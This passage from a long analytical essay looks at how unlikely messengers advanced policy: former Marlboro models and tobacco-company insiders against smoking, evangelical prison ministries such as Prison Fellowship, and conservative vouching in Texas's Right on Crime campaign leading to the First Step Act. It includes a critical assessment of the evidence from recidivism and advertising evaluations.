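While the crews were interviewing McLaren, Philip Morris vice president George Knox told a reporter that the company had no record of McLaren in its advertisements, and implied that it was all a hoax. McLaren had X-rays of his lungs and cheque stubs from Marlboro modelling work, and Blum thought these convinced some of the reporters. McLaren also produced an affidavit from a talent agency that had represented him.

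In September, after McLaren's death, a company spokeswoman conceded that he had appeared in a shop display for Marlboro Texan Poker Cards, as one of four cowboys at a card game. The editors of *Tobacco Control* noted the concession beside Connolly's obituary of him. The Los Angeles Times' *Lung Cancer Ends the Life of Former 'Marlboro Man'* had gone further, describing him as one of several dozen men who portrayed the Marlboro Man in print advertisements. His partner produced a magazine advertisement that she said showed him, though the company is not known to have confirmed this.

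Philip Morris was therefore wrong to suggest a hoax, but McLaren's supporters had overstated the agreed evidence by calling him "the Marlboro Man". The title sounds like one famous person, and Darrell Winfield, the main model for many years, had the best claim to it. If Connolly had introduced McLaren as a man who had modelled for a Marlboro promotion, and had brought the picture to Richmond, Knox would have had little to deny. In 1995, after the company's concession, The Spokesman-Review's *TV’s ‘Marlboro Man’ Dies Of Lung Cancer* still described McLaren as an actor who "claimed" to have been a Marlboro Man.

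A campaign that relies on a witness's identity should therefore collect contracts, payment records and pictures before the witness first appears in public, and describe them in terms those documents support. Opponents will look for an exaggeration because it is easier to attack than the medical evidence.

### Insiders who supplied facts

Jeffrey Wigand knew things that Reynolds and the models did not, because he had been head of research at Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest American cigarette maker, from 1989 until it dismissed him in 1993. In November 1995 he testified in Mississippi's lawsuit to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. He said that the company had used ammonia compounds to increase the effect of nicotine, that a company lawyer had removed damaging material from the minutes of a scientific meeting, and that the chief executive had lied to Congress about whether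 nicotine was addictive.

Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for breaking a confidentiality agreement and compiled a 500-page dossier on his private life. The Wall Street Journal investigated the dossier and found scant or contradictory evidence for many of its serious charges. Like McLaren, Wigand faced personal attacks from a tobacco company, but in his case lawyers could compare his testimony with company papers. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had copied thousands of pages, which reached Congress and the press in 1994. In one document, from 1963, the company's top lawyer wrote that it was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug".

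Victor Crawford, a former Maryland state senator, had lobbied for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association. In 1995, while dying of throat cancer, he spoke publicly about its political methods. He told the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that the industry could rarely win in a town where the health campaigners were the councillors' friends and neighbours, so its first priority was to move decisions to the state or federal level, where professional lobbyists had the advantage.

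Events in California fit his account. When Los Angeles banned smoking in restaurants in 1993, tobacco interests backed a state bill that would have taken away cities' power to regulate smoking, according to a Los Angeles Times report in *Newsclips 1991*. Knowing this tactic helped campaigners decide where to fight, but it is hard to name a law that passed because Crawford revealed it.

The insiders who supplied evidence had the clearer effect on lawsuits. Wigand's evidence and the internal papers undermined the manufacturers' defence that they had been honest about nicotine, although Mississippi had sued in 1994, before he testified. Mississippi settled in 1997 and 46 other states in 1998. Court-ordered disclosure, especially in Minnesota's case, produced far more documents than any single insider could have taken.

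The documents also mattered to the federal government's case. At the 1992 Philip Morris meeting, Alan Blum asked what a racketeering conviction would do to the company, and the chairman dismissed the question as pure speculation. In 1999 the Justice Department brought a civil racketeering suit. A federal judge eventually ordered the manufacturers to publish corrective statements about the dangers of smoking, which ran in newspapers and on television from November 2017, as *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements* recounts.

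### Did the advertisements work?

Health departments also ran paid advertisements featuring insiders and former models. One television spot cut between pictures of McLaren as a young man in a Stetson and pictures of him dying in hospital, while his brother asked how independent he could be with all those tubes in him.

In 1993, Massachusetts began a large anti-smoking campaign, funded by its new cigarette tax, that included spots with industry insiders. Siegel and Biener (2000), in *The Impact of an Antismoking Media Campaign on Progression to Established Smoking*, followed 592 young people in the state for four years. Those who were 12 or 13 at the start and remembered seeing anti-smoking advertisements on television had about half the odds of becoming established smokers (odds ratio 0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.93). The study found no such effect among those who were 14 or 15.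 Since nobody assigned the children to see the advertisements, those who remembered them may already have been less inclined to smoke. The study also measured exposure to the whole television campaign, so it cannot show what the insiders contributed.

*Evaluation of Antismoking Advertising Campaigns* (Goldman and Glantz, 1998) reviewed 186 focus groups, with more than 1,500 children and adults, that advertising agencies had run mainly for state campaigns. Participants responded best to advertisements about the industry's manipulation of the public and about second-hand smoke. Warnings about long-term illness did poorly, so testimony from a dying model may also do poorly if its main message is that cigarettes kill. But people in focus groups report what impresses them, and may be wrong about what would change their behaviour.

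The national "truth" campaign, which began in 2000 with money from the states' settlement, attacked the industry directly, often by quoting its own documents. In *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence*, Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared media markets that received different amounts of the advertising. Smoking among students in the eighth, tenth and twelfth grades fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and they attributed about 22% of the fall, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. In *The Influence of the National truth Campaign on Smoking Initiation*, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) followed individuals from 1997 to 2004 and found that those with greater exposure to the campaign had a lower risk of starting to smoke (relative risk 0.80). These designs are stronger than asking people which advertisements they remember,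 though markets can differ in ways that researchers fail to measure.

The "truth" campaign mostly used rebellious teenagers as messengers, and nobody expected them to defend cigarette companies. Its success therefore suggests that an attack on the industry can work without an unlikely ally. Wigand and Williams may still have helped by exposing the conduct that the teenagers talked about.

Philip Morris ran its own campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", at about the same time. A cigarette company is a surprising source of advice not to smoke, so on the simplest theory of source cues the campaign should have been persuasive. *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly and colleagues, 2002) compared national telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds from before "truth" began and ten months into it. Exposure to "truth" was associated with stronger anti-tobacco attitudes, but young people who had seen the Philip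 Morris advertisements were more open to smoking. Teenagers may have distrusted the company or found its advertisements dull. The comparison cannot settle which, because the campaigns differed in both speaker and message.

None of these evaluations separates the effect of the messenger from that of the message. To do that, researchers would have to give the same script to a former cigarette model and to an unknown patient with the same illness, show each version to a randomly chosen group of viewers, and compare how many in each group smoked a year later.

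## Speaking from religious work: evangelical prison ministries

Charles Colson was a political operative who rose quickly in the Nixon White House. Dagan and Teles wrote in National Affairs that he engineered the burglary aimed at the psychiatric records of Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, but in another version of the article they wrote only that he was later accused of it. Colson pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and served seven months in federal prison in 1974 and early 1975. Prison Fellowship (2026), the ministry he founded in 1976, dates his prison term to that year instead.

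Colson had become a born-again Christian in 1973, as the Watergate scandal was closing in on him. He left prison convinced that he should help other offenders find the redemption he had found, and he worked at it until he died in 2012. The timing can make his conversion look like a bid for leniency, but he continued this work long after it could have helped him with a judge or parole board.

### Volunteers and orthodoxy

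Prison Fellowship changed evangelical opinion partly by taking churchgoers into prisons. Thousands of volunteers met prisoners, saw the conditions they lived in and formed friendships that did not fit the stereotype of criminals. Dagan and Teles consider this the most important way Colson spread his criticism of prisons.

By Prison Fellowship's own count, more than 350,000 people have joined its Bible studies or their successor programme, and more than 13 million children have received Christmas presents on behalf of a parent in prison. These figures show that the ministry reached many people, but not how many of its volunteers changed their minds. Volunteers probably had some sympathy for prisoners already, so only a survey before and after their first visits could show how much the visits changed them.

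Colson's own standing mattered more with conservative leaders. He was strictly orthodox on abortion and gay rights, and by the 1990s he was mixing with Billy Graham, James Dobson and Pat Robertson. Conservatives may suspect that a colleague who calls for gentler prisons is drifting left on everything, but Colson's record made that hard to believe of him.

Libertarians were easier to dismiss than Colson because they disagreed with mainstream conservatives about much besides prisons. Julie Stewart, who had worked at the libertarian Cato Institute, founded Families Against Mandatory Minimums in 1992 and persuaded Congress to moderate federal drug sentences slightly. "I didn't think it would be so hard," she said in 2012. Colson's orthodoxy did not bring quick success either. Conservatives couldn't dismiss his view of prisons, but they thought it eccentric for many years.

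Colson also used moral reframing. When the prevailing view was that criminals were incorrigible and that "nothing works" to rehabilitate them, he argued that true Christianity required faith in redemption. An evangelical who believed that God could save anyone could not easily maintain that prisoners were beyond help. This gave believers a reason to want decent prisons and help on release, but a weaker reason to want shorter sentences, because a prisoner can be redeemed and still serve his full term.

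Colson cultivated dozens of Republican politicians, including George W. Bush, Sam Brownback of Kansas and the congressman Frank Wolf. He also influenced donors. The billionaire B. Wayne Hughes paid for a successful campaign to soften California's "three strikes" law, years after Colson impressed him at a meeting in the Reagan Library. In Texas, the oilman Tim Dunn started a conservative think tank's work on criminal justice after listening to Colson on the radio. Both donors have credited Colson, which is better evidence of his influence than a claim from his ministry would be.

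### Pat Nolan and the choice of issues

Pat Nolan, the former California legislator, took a plea bargain after the FBI sting in which agents posed as lobbyists for a fictional shrimp-processing company. While he was in prison, mutual friends put him in touch with Colson.

Accounts differ on how long he served. Dagan and Teles give 25 months. When Prison Fellowship (2026) presented him with an award in April 2026, it said he had served more than 32 months and was later pardoned. The longer figure may include time in a halfway house, but the ministry did not explain it. Either way, he spent more than two years in prison, compared with Colson's seven months.

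In 1996 Colson invited Nolan to run Justice Fellowship, the ministry's policy arm. Nolan handled the daily politics, while Colson gave general guidance and sometimes made a personal appeal. Both men had friends from earlier conservative battles, and Nolan had met many of his through the youth organisation Young Americans for Freedom and Reagan's campaigns. He could ask senior conservatives for small favours, such as a phone call or a written endorsement, and some who agreed later did much more. Newt Gingrich told a conference in 2015 that Colson and Nolan had been "absolutely central" to his change of mind.

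Nolan's first campaigns, in the late 1990s, were for prisoners' religious freedom. He then worked for the Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003, which required the federal government to collect figures on sexual assault in prisons and created a commission to draft standards for preventing it. The Second Chance Act, which Bush signed in 2008, provided federal support to help released prisoners settle back into their communities.

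None of these measures required releasing anyone early, which is probably the main reason they came before changes to sentence lengths. A politician could vote to prevent prison rape without saying that any sentence was too harsh. Re-entry programmes serve people whom the state is about to release anyway, and voters who fear crime have an obvious interest in the programmes' success. Shorter sentences are harder to defend because an opponent can point to a crime that the offender committed when he would otherwise still have been in prison. Republicans had used this kind of attack in the 1988 presidential election, over a Massachusetts prisoner named Willie Horton.

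The early issues also suited evangelicals because, according to Dagan and Teles, they involved religious freedom, ending a moral outrage and encouraging redemption. The Southern Baptist Convention and the Family Research Council, a leading group on the religious right, endorsed the bills. Some of the religious groups later supported a harder cause, reducing the gap between sentences for crack and powder cocaine. Cooperating on the easier bills may have prepared them for it, though the groups willing to go further may have been more sympathetic from the start.

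The drawback of choosing these issues was that neither Act did much directly to reduce the number of people in prison. Even so, the 2003 law has had lasting administrative effects. The Texas Department of Criminal Justice's *Publications* page still lists audits under the law and annual reports from an ombudsman whose job the law created or shaped. These documents show that officials now monitor assaults, but they don't show how far assaults have fallen.

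### The Open Society Institute

Colson and Nolan had help from liberals as well as conservatives in passing these laws. The Washington office of the Open Society Institute, the liberal foundation of the financier George Soros, worked on the Second Chance Act from the start. The office managed a coalition of left-wing and right-wing organisations that planned strategy, lobbied legislators and produced publicity documents.

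The coalition also brokered a compromise over federal money for religious groups, a dispute that could have defeated the bill. Many liberals object to public funding for organisations that preach to the people they help, while evangelicals had little reason to support a re-entry law that excluded their ministries. Each side needed to hear from someone it trusted that the terms were acceptable, and a coalition with members from both sides was well placed to find such people.

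The coalition never gave itself a public name. Gene Guerrero, who worked on the issue at the foundation, told Dagan and Teles, "We never did anything in the name of the coalition". Members could join one initiative and stay out of the next. This protected the conservatives, who would have found it harder to vouch for the bill as members of a body run by a Soros foundation. The campaigners were open about the bills' support from both parties, but described it as "strange bedfellows" rather than centrism.

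### Did the prison programmes work?

The ministries also claimed that their programmes stopped people from returning to crime. Prison Fellowship was not an unlikely ally on this question, since any organisation is likely to say that its own programme works.

Its best-known programme was the InnerChange Freedom Initiative. It opened in April 1997 in about half of the Carol Vance Unit, a 378-bed prison near Houston, with the support of Bush, then governor of Texas. Prison Fellowship paid for the staff and teaching materials, and the state paid for housing and security. Prisoners spent 16 to 24 months on Bible study, work, education and life skills. A Christian mentor from the Houston area was supposed to meet each man weekly, and the programme supported him for six to twelve months after his release. Prisoners of any religion or none could apply, but they had to accept that the programme was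 thoroughly Christian.

Two evaluations followed the same 177 men, all released before September 2000. One, by Trusty and Eisenberg (2003), in *Initial Process and Outcome Evaluation of the InnerChange Freedom Initiative*, covered the state's own figures. The other, which Prison Fellowship funded, was by Johnson and Larson (2002), in *The InnerChange Freedom Initiative*, and it reanalysed the state's data. Both compared the men with 1,754 prisoners who met the entry criteria but had not taken part, and who were similar in race, age, offence and risk of reoffending. The results over two years depend on which participants one counts:

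| Group | Men | Arrested again | Back in prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates of the programme | 75 | 17.3% | 8% |
| Entered but did not graduate | 102 | 50% | 36% |
| Everyone who entered | 177 | 36.2% | 24.3% |
| Matched comparison group | 1,754 | 35% | 20.3% |

Prison Fellowship and its supporters publicised the figure for graduates. According to Christianity Today, the study was released at a White House meeting where President Bush hugged Robert Sutton, a convicted murderer who by then worked for InnerChange. The Forward's *Faith-Based Prison Program's Success Questioned* reports that the director of the White House office for faith-based programmes also cited the apparent success.

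Mark Kleiman, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, attacked this use of the study in his Slate article *Faith-Based Fudging* (2003) as "counting the winners and ignoring the losers". Anne Piehl, a Harvard professor who had reviewed the study before publication, told him it was "cooking the books".

The problem is selection bias, which arises when the way people enter a group also affects the outcome being measured. To graduate, a man had to complete 16 months of the programme in prison and at least six months of support outside. He also had to have held a job and been active in a church for the previous three months. These conditions excluded many of the men who returned to prison. A man who went back eight weeks after his release, for example, could not meet them and was counted as a non-graduate.

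A programme with no effect could produce the same result. Suppose 100 men enter and 20 of them will return to prison whether or not they take part. If 16 of those 20 drop out, along with 34 of the other 80, then 50 men graduate and only four of them return to prison. The rate for graduates is 8%, although the rate for all 100 men is still 20%.

Johnson and Larson's summary gives the result for all participants, and they acknowledged that such a strict definition of a graduate could understate reoffending. They had originally planned a much better test, randomly assigning eligible applicants to InnerChange or another prison. But the programme took only men who were going home to the Houston area and whom the prison trusted to work outside its walls. Although Texas had more than 138,000 prisoners, too few qualified to fill the places, so almost every eligible applicant got in, leaving nobody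 for a control group.

Supporters had a more serious reply than the publicity suggested. BreakPoint, Colson's commentary programme, argued that the course should be judged by the people who completed it. It weakened its case by comparing the 8% of graduates who returned to prison within two years with a national figure of 67%, which counted new arrests over three years. The evangelical magazine WORLD made the same point more carefully. Its column *Do you believe in magic?* explained the legal scholar Alexander Volokh's view that a study must count everyone who starts the course, even a man who leaves after an hour. The sequel, *More on faith-based prison programs*, replied that this rule makes it impossible to measure the benefit to prisoners who sincerely take part.

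The reply is partly right. Of the 102 men who did not graduate, 51 left on early parole, and some participants spent only days in the programme. An average over everyone who entered may therefore hide a benefit to those who stayed. But to find that benefit, researchers would need to compare the graduates with equally determined men who never had the chance to join. The state evaluators came closest with a group of 560 prisoners who volunteered for InnerChange but did not enter, for example because their remaining sentences were the wrong length. Of these men, 19% returned to prison within two years, compared with 24% of those who entered.

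The figures also don't prove that InnerChange did harm. With only 177 participants, the four-point difference from the matched group could easily be chance. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about three points in the programme's favour to eleven points against it. The volunteers may also have been higher-risk than their records showed. Texas chaplains told Johnson and Larson that some of the worst "cons" in the state would apply to impress the parole board.

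Earlier research on Prison Fellowship's Bible studies has a similar weakness. Johnson and colleagues found that prisoners in four New York prisons who attended at least ten sessions in a year were less likely to be arrested after release, but these men may already have been more determined to change than those who attended fewer.

### The claim of 2026

InnerChange's successor, the Prison Fellowship Academy, is a year-long course that was running in the same Texas prison by 2018 (Greene, 2018, *From Loner to Leader*). In May 2026, Prison Fellowship announced that the federal Bureau of Prisons had approved the Academy as an evidence-based programme under the First Step Act. It cited a recent study by the Texas prison department in which 6% of participants reoffended, a rate 53.8% lower than that of a group with similar backgrounds and criminal histories. This implies that about 13% of the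 comparison group reoffended.

The announcement does not name the study, and the Texas Department of Criminal Justice's public list of publications includes no evaluation of the Academy, though the result may be in one of the department's broader reports. Without the study, outsiders cannot tell whether "participants" means everyone who enrolled or only those who finished, which was the central question in the 2003 dispute.

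How the Academy's 6% compares with the state average also depends on the length of the follow-up. According to figures from the state's Legislative Budget Board, reproduced by Lee College, 9.1% of all prisoners released in Texas in fiscal year 2021 returned within two years and 16.9% within three. The 6% is far below the state average if it covers three years, but if it covers two, the gap is only about three percentage points, and careful selection of participants could account for it. Neither the department nor the ministry has published the study, so the 53.8% is still a claim by an interested party.

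### Where the ministries' agenda stops

Prison Fellowship remains active in politics. Its president, Heather Rice-Minus, worked for years to pass the First Step Act. In October 2026, the organisation publicised a "day of action" in Washington. Its new partnership with the Bureau of Prisons will bring the Academy to a federal prison in Oklahoma, and more than 30 federal wardens have joined its leadership course.

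IPPR's *Criminal justice reform* summarises a 2013 essay for a British think tank in which Nolan set out the principles behind this kind of reform. He wanted productive activities to fill each prisoner's day, mentors for offenders, dialogue between offenders and victims, and well-coordinated supervision after release. He would reserve expensive prison space for dangerous offenders and punish parole violations immediately.

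That list leaves out much of what liberal reformers want. It omits racial disparities and shorter sentences for people convicted of serious violence, who would presumably count as dangerous. The ministries do work with such people. Dennis Boyd, the prisoner whom Greene profiled at the Academy, was a robber who had spent 39 years in prison. Prison Fellowship could offer him a mentor and a safer place to live, but Nolan's principles do not cover when a man like Boyd should be released.

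## Vouching within one's own party: Texas and Right on Crime

The prison ministries had worked mainly on federal law, but states run most American prisons. In the mid-2000s Pat Nolan began hosting occasional lunches where conservative friends discussed how to make prison reform legitimate in their movement. The guests had moral or personal motives, but they soon realised that state officials would care about money. Norquist, quoted in National Affairs, called the possible savings "pennies" compared with the cost of federal entitlements, but "a huge lever" for a state legislator with little else to control.

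The cost of prisons alone had not changed conservative policy before. Officials had complained about it since the 1980s, and in 1989 newspapers reported a study in which more than 60% of released prisoners were back in trouble with the law within three years. *The Social Construction of Policy Feedback* (Dagan and Teles, 2015) cites such reports to show that the evidence was available long before conservatives acted on it. Dagan and Teles argue that information about a policy's results matters only once politicians judge the results to be bad and important, and that party loyalty shapes both judgements. Conservatives needed someone they trusted to tell them that they could worry about prisons and still be conservatives.

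### Where the idea of identity vouching comes from

Dagan and Teles took the term "identity vouching" from *Modeling Facts, Culture, and Cognition in the Gun Debate* (2005) by Braman, Kahan and Grimmelmann, whose earlier research had found that people's cultural outlook explained their views on gun control better than their party, race or gender did. People tended to reject evidence that threatened what their group valued, so more data would not settle the dispute. Braman and his colleagues proposed starting with a policy that people of opposed outlooks could each see as affirming their way of life. In the next step, identity vouching, public figures whom each group trusted would advocate the policy. Once neither group regarded it as a defeat, members of both could take evidence from outsiders seriously.

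The article's example was French abortion law, which allowed a woman to have an abortion if she certified a personal emergency, and let nobody review her certificate. Religious traditionalists could see the certificate as a sign that life was sacred, while others could see the absence of review as respect for a woman's autonomy. According to the article, the two sides trusted each other enough to try counselling and support for single mothers only after the law passed, and these measures reduced the number of abortions.

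The paper illustrated the argument with a computer simulation of 10,000 people divided equally among four cultural groups. Each person gained by agreeing with her eight neighbours, and gained twice as much if the belief they shared was true. At each step she adopted the belief of whichever neighbour in her own group had done best. When 25 people in each group were given the true belief, it failed to spread. It prevailed when the number was raised to 500, or when agreement on the truth was made 25 times as valuable as agreement on a falsehood. To represent a society after vouching, the paper changed the rule so that people could also learn from successful neighbours in other groups, and concluded that beliefs would then converge quickly.

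The simulation assumes that vouching makes people willing to learn from outsiders, so it cannot be evidence that vouching has this effect. Psychological research did support a narrower claim by Braman and colleagues, that people judge what a policy means partly by who sponsors it.

Braman and colleagues had pointed to a "third way" group on guns that had enlisted the senators John McCain and Joe Lieberman, and they thought politicians would welcome an option between the extremes. Dagan and Teles (2012) changed the idea of vouching when they applied it to prisons in *The Conservative War on Prisons*, arguing that only "rock-ribbed partisans, not squishy moderates" could do it successfully. A moderate risks very little by calling a policy conservative, and the people he needs to persuade already doubt that he is one of them.

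### Texas from 2003 to 2007

Texas was an unlikely place for reform to start. It added more than 100,000 prison beds between 1987 and 2000 and carried out more executions than any other state.

Liberals did some of the early work. Around 2000, activists at the Texas branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) began working with conservative legislators. They got some police reforms passed after a scandal in Tulia, a tiny town where officers had arrested dozens of black residents on bogus charges. Some legislators justified the reforms by citing the biblical commandment against bearing false witness. One of the activists, Scott Henson, built a strong relationship with the Republican representative Ray Allen over their shared concern about government surveillance after the September 11 attacks.

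When Republicans won control of the state House in 2003, Henson's group saw an opportunity. It wrote in a strategy paper that Republican leaders could take progressive positions on criminal justice, while Democrats, afraid of looking soft, ran "for the door". Republicans were also now competing mainly with one another, and some wanted an issue that would set them apart. Allen became chairman of the House Corrections Committee and sponsored a bill to reduce basic drug possession from a felony to a misdemeanour. A compromise version passed.

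In 2005 Tom Craddick, the first Republican speaker of the Texas House in more than a century, made Jerry Madden, a Republican from Plano, chairman of the House Corrections Committee. Madden remembers being told, "Don't build new prisons. They cost too much." He had little experience with prisons but was a reliable conservative who opposed abortion and gay marriage. He worked with John Whitmire, a Democrat who had helped direct the prison building of the 1990s and had survived an armed robbery in his garage.

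The two men concluded that too many people were failing probation and going to prison, and that too many of those released soon offended again. Their first bill would have cut the maximum length of probation so that officers could stop supervising people who had behaved reliably for years and spend more time on those likely to reoffend. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Rick Perry vetoed it, citing objections from the state's prosecutors.

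Two years later, state analysts forecast that Texas would run out of prison space. Dagan and Teles report this forecast in three ways. Their National Affairs article gives an increase of 17,000 prisoners over five years, their New America paper gives an increase of 14,000, or 9%, and *The Conservative War on Prisons* gives a shortage of 17,700 beds by 2012. The last two figures can both be right because the prisons were already over capacity. The 17,000 may be the bed shortage, mislabelled as growth in prisoners.

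The prison department asked for three new prisons, but Madden and Whitmire proposed reducing the demand for beds instead. Their analysis came from Tony Fabelo of the Council of State Governments, an organisation that helps officials of both parties work together. Fabelo had been a Texas official until 2003, when Governor Perry abolished his job after he refused to support Perry's crime policies. Madden had also asked activists from left and right to revise the vetoed probation plan together.

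The legislature passed the revised plan and spent about $241 million on programmes to reduce reoffending. The money paid for addiction treatment, halfway houses, and short-term lockups where people who broke minor probation rules could be held instead of going to prison. Perry accepted the package this time. Madden and Whitmire partly credit a meeting they held with him shortly before the session.

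Texas expected a large budget surplus in 2007, so it could have afforded the new prisons. But it could not crowd more people into the old ones, as California did. After a thirty-year lawsuit over prison conditions, state law required the attorney general and the governor to certify any increase in prisoners once the system neared capacity. Politicians therefore had to choose openly between building prisons and imprisoning fewer people.

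By late 2012 the number of prisoners had not risen since the reforms, and Texas had closed a prison for the first time in decades. The reforms probably contributed, since they paid for alternatives that judges and probation officers could use immediately. But comparing the prison population with a forecast is a weak test of their effect. The analysts may have expected too much growth, and falling crime would have reduced the need for prison beds anyway. Texas also still had one of the largest prison systems in the country.

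Vouching seems to have played a modest part in the 2007 vote. Craddick wanted to save money before any national campaign presented this as a conservative reason to stop building prisons, and he had the power to choose the committee's chairman. Madden and Whitmire had votes and committee posts. The Texans' vouching mattered more afterwards, when legislators elsewhere were deciding whether to copy them.

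### Right on Crime and its signatories

Marc Levin did much to spread the Texas story. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, the state's leading conservative think tank, had hired him in 2005 as its first crime analyst, with money from the oilman Tim Dunn. The foundation belongs to the State Policy Network, which links free-market think tanks in every state. In 2012 Levin was the only full-time crime analyst at any of them, so conservatives in other states turned to him. He spoke in Colorado, Ohio and South Carolina, while Madden toured legislatures from South Carolina to North Dakota. Adam Gelb, who directed criminal justice work at the Pew Charitable Trusts, a wealthy centrist foundation, told Dagan and Teles that the story appealed because people assume that if Texas does something, "by definition it's not going to be soft."

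Levin turned this effort into Right on Crime, which began in 2010, though some accounts date it a year or two later. Its centrepiece was a Statement of Principles that declared the American justice system broken. Levin's foundation ran the campaign, and Nolan recruited the prominent signatories from his friends and their acquaintances.

The signatories came from nearly every part of the conservative movement. Norquist and Meese signed, as did Tony Perkins, president of the Family Research Council, who had doubted the value of prison since working as a guard in Louisiana when he was young. William Bennett also signed. He had attacked Koop's advice on AIDS as education secretary, then directed federal drug policy and in 1989 pressed the states for harsher drug penalties. Another signatory, the political scientist John DiIulio, had published an article in The Wall Street Journal in 1994 headlined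 "Let 'Em Rot", but five years later he wrote in the same paper that two million prisoners were enough.

The main political threat to a Republican legislator who voted for shorter sentences was a challenger in his own party's primary. Right on Crime let him answer that Reagan's attorney general and the head of the Family Research Council held the same view. Nolan said he and his colleagues wanted reform to have "total legitimacy" among conservatives.

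Newt Gingrich's experience is the best evidence that the protection worked. His 1994 Contract with America had promised more imprisonment, but in January 2011 he and Nolan wrote in The Washington Post that the justice system was broken and that conservatives must lead the way in fixing it. Gingrich then ran for president in what Dagan and Teles call a vicious primary, and none of his rivals used the article against him. They surely would have if they had expected Republican voters to object to it. But the voters may have stopped caring about crime, in which case Gingrich needed less protection than the campaigners thought.

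The 2012 Republican platform also said that prisons should try to rehabilitate people as well as punish them. Jeb Bush and Rick Perry, both candidates for the 2016 nomination, signed the Statement of Principles, although Perry had vetoed Madden's first bill ten years earlier.

### Who paid for the advocates

Conservative donors gave little to prison reform, so reformers got much of their money from other sources. Pew paid for advocacy by Nolan and Levin, and sent Madden to speak in states where its experts were already advising officials. The openly liberal Public Welfare Foundation made grants in the late 2000s to Levin's think tank and to Nolan's Justice Fellowship. "They use different words, which is what we want them to do," said Seema Gajwani, who ran the foundation's criminal justice programme. Gelb said conservatives held "the cards on this issue", and Pew expected liberals to agree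 to reform once conservatives had.

The two foundations did not hide their grants or advertise them. Dagan and Teles note that, unlike many campaigning organisations, the foundations needed no public credit to raise funds. They could therefore let conservatives present the reforms as their own.

This arrangement invited the suspicion that liberals had bought the advocates, since they were paying some of the costs. The conservatives' best defence was that they had held their views before they received the grants. Colson's ministry had worked on prisons for decades before Pew gave it anything, and a conservative donor had started Levin's programme before either foundation supported it. The grants let these people travel and publish more, but were not the source of their views. A foundation that recruited conservatives who had never shown any interest in prisons could not have made this defence.

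Pew also supplied the policies. Under a method called "justice reinvestment", analysts studied why a state's prisons were filling and suggested ways to hold fewer low-level offenders. The state then moved some of the savings into alternatives such as drug treatment and intensive probation. Pew and the federal government paid for most of the analysis, so legislators who had accepted that prisons were wasteful got a practical programme at little or no cost.

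The method began as a more ambitious liberal idea. In 2003 the Open Society Institute proposed moving part of the $54 billion that Americans spent on prisons into schools, clinics and parks in the neighbourhoods that most prisoners came from. But in a Connecticut pilot, most of the money went to halfway houses, probation and other parts of the justice system. When Pew took over as the main funder, it accepted this narrower version and described it in terms of performance and accountability, as conservatives already did with schools. Dagan and Teles wrote for New America that Pew had first tested its wording with a conservative pollster, but National Affairs later corrected a similar statement in its version of their article.

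The liberals gave up some of their own aims by leaving the argument to conservatives. In 2013 a group that included leaders of the ACLU and the Sentencing Project, a liberal research organisation, complained that the resulting cuts in imprisonment were too small and criticised how states spent the savings. Heather Schoenfeld of Northwestern University, reviewing *Prison Break* in The Washington Monthly, objected to the language. She argued that if politicians describe mass imprisonment as a bad investment, they never have to admit the harm their policies did to prisoners and their families. Gajwani thought the wording was worth accepting if it meant fewer prisoners.

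### Model bills and the spread to other states

Many state legislators have few staff and little time to study sentencing. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of conservative state legislators, offers its members model bills to introduce in their own states. Members who use a model bill save drafting and research, and learn what position other conservatives regard as correct. In the 1990s, ALEC used model bills to promote mandatory minimum sentences, "three strikes" laws and private prisons.

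In 2007 ALEC hired Michael Hough, a friend of Nolan's, to run its criminal justice task force. Nolan soon persuaded ALEC to endorse the Second Chance Act. Within a few years Nolan, Hough and Madden had ALEC distributing bills to reduce prison populations, based on proposals from Gelb's team at Pew. A Republican in another state could then introduce Pew's recommendations under a conservative label.

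The same ALEC committee had promoted "stand your ground" gun laws, which drew fierce criticism after the killing of Trayvon Martin, an unarmed black teenager, in Florida in 2012. ALEC announced it would disband the committee, but according to Hough, it kept the committee to work only on sentencing and dropped its earlier model bills on mandatory minimums and private prisons.

South Carolina passed major reforms in 2010, North Carolina and Louisiana in 2011, Georgia in 2012 and 2013, and Mississippi in 2014. Republicans controlled both legislative chambers in all five states, and all but North Carolina had Republican governors. By 2016, according to Schoenfeld's review, 33 states had passed some version of justice reinvestment. It is hard to say how many of them acted because of vouching, since nearly all received the same technical help and faced similar costs. Schoenfeld's research in Florida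 suggested that conservatives there had taken up reform less readily than conservatives elsewhere. She pointed out that Dagan and Teles had mainly interviewed conservatives who already favoured reform, and such people are likely to overestimate how far their views have spread.

### The First Step Act

Congress moved more slowly than the states. In 2015 the Republican James Sensenbrenner and the Democrat Bobby Scott introduced a broad bill on federal prisons. They had drafted it with Pew's advice and promoted it as an extension of what states had already done. A separate sentencing bill had support from both parties in 2016, but the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Ted Cruz tried to block it. Cotton argued that the United States had too few people in prison. Republicans could now support reform and still be considered good conservatives, but they could also still oppose it.

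In 2016 Dagan and Teles feared that Donald Trump would set off a punitive backlash. Two years later Trump signed the First Step Act, after pressing reluctant Senate leaders to hold a vote. The law expanded federal prison programmes to reduce reoffending, gave prisoners more time off for good behaviour, banned the use of restraints on pregnant women and eased mandatory minimum sentences for low-level drug offences. In The Washington Monthly in 2026, Levin called the law the movement's high-water mark.

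Trump's role suggests that a campaign can need a powerful backer as well as a respectable idea. By 2018 Right on Crime had been vouching for reform for eight years, and Senate leaders still hesitated. Trump's support made it easier for Republican senators to vote for the bill, because his voters also voted in their primaries.

### The conditions for success

Dagan and Teles do not think that campaigners can repeat this success on most issues. They single out four conditions that made it possible.

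The most basic was falling crime. From the 1970s to the 1990s, politicians won votes by proposing harsher punishment. Crime then fell steeply, and after September 2001 voters worried more about terrorism. Democrats had also supported tough laws, above all the federal crime bill of 1994, so Republicans no longer gained much by attacking them on crime. Reformers could therefore ask Republican politicians to change position without asking them to give up a winning issue. In Texas and Georgia, Republicans controlled the whole state government, so they also had to find the money for the prisons.

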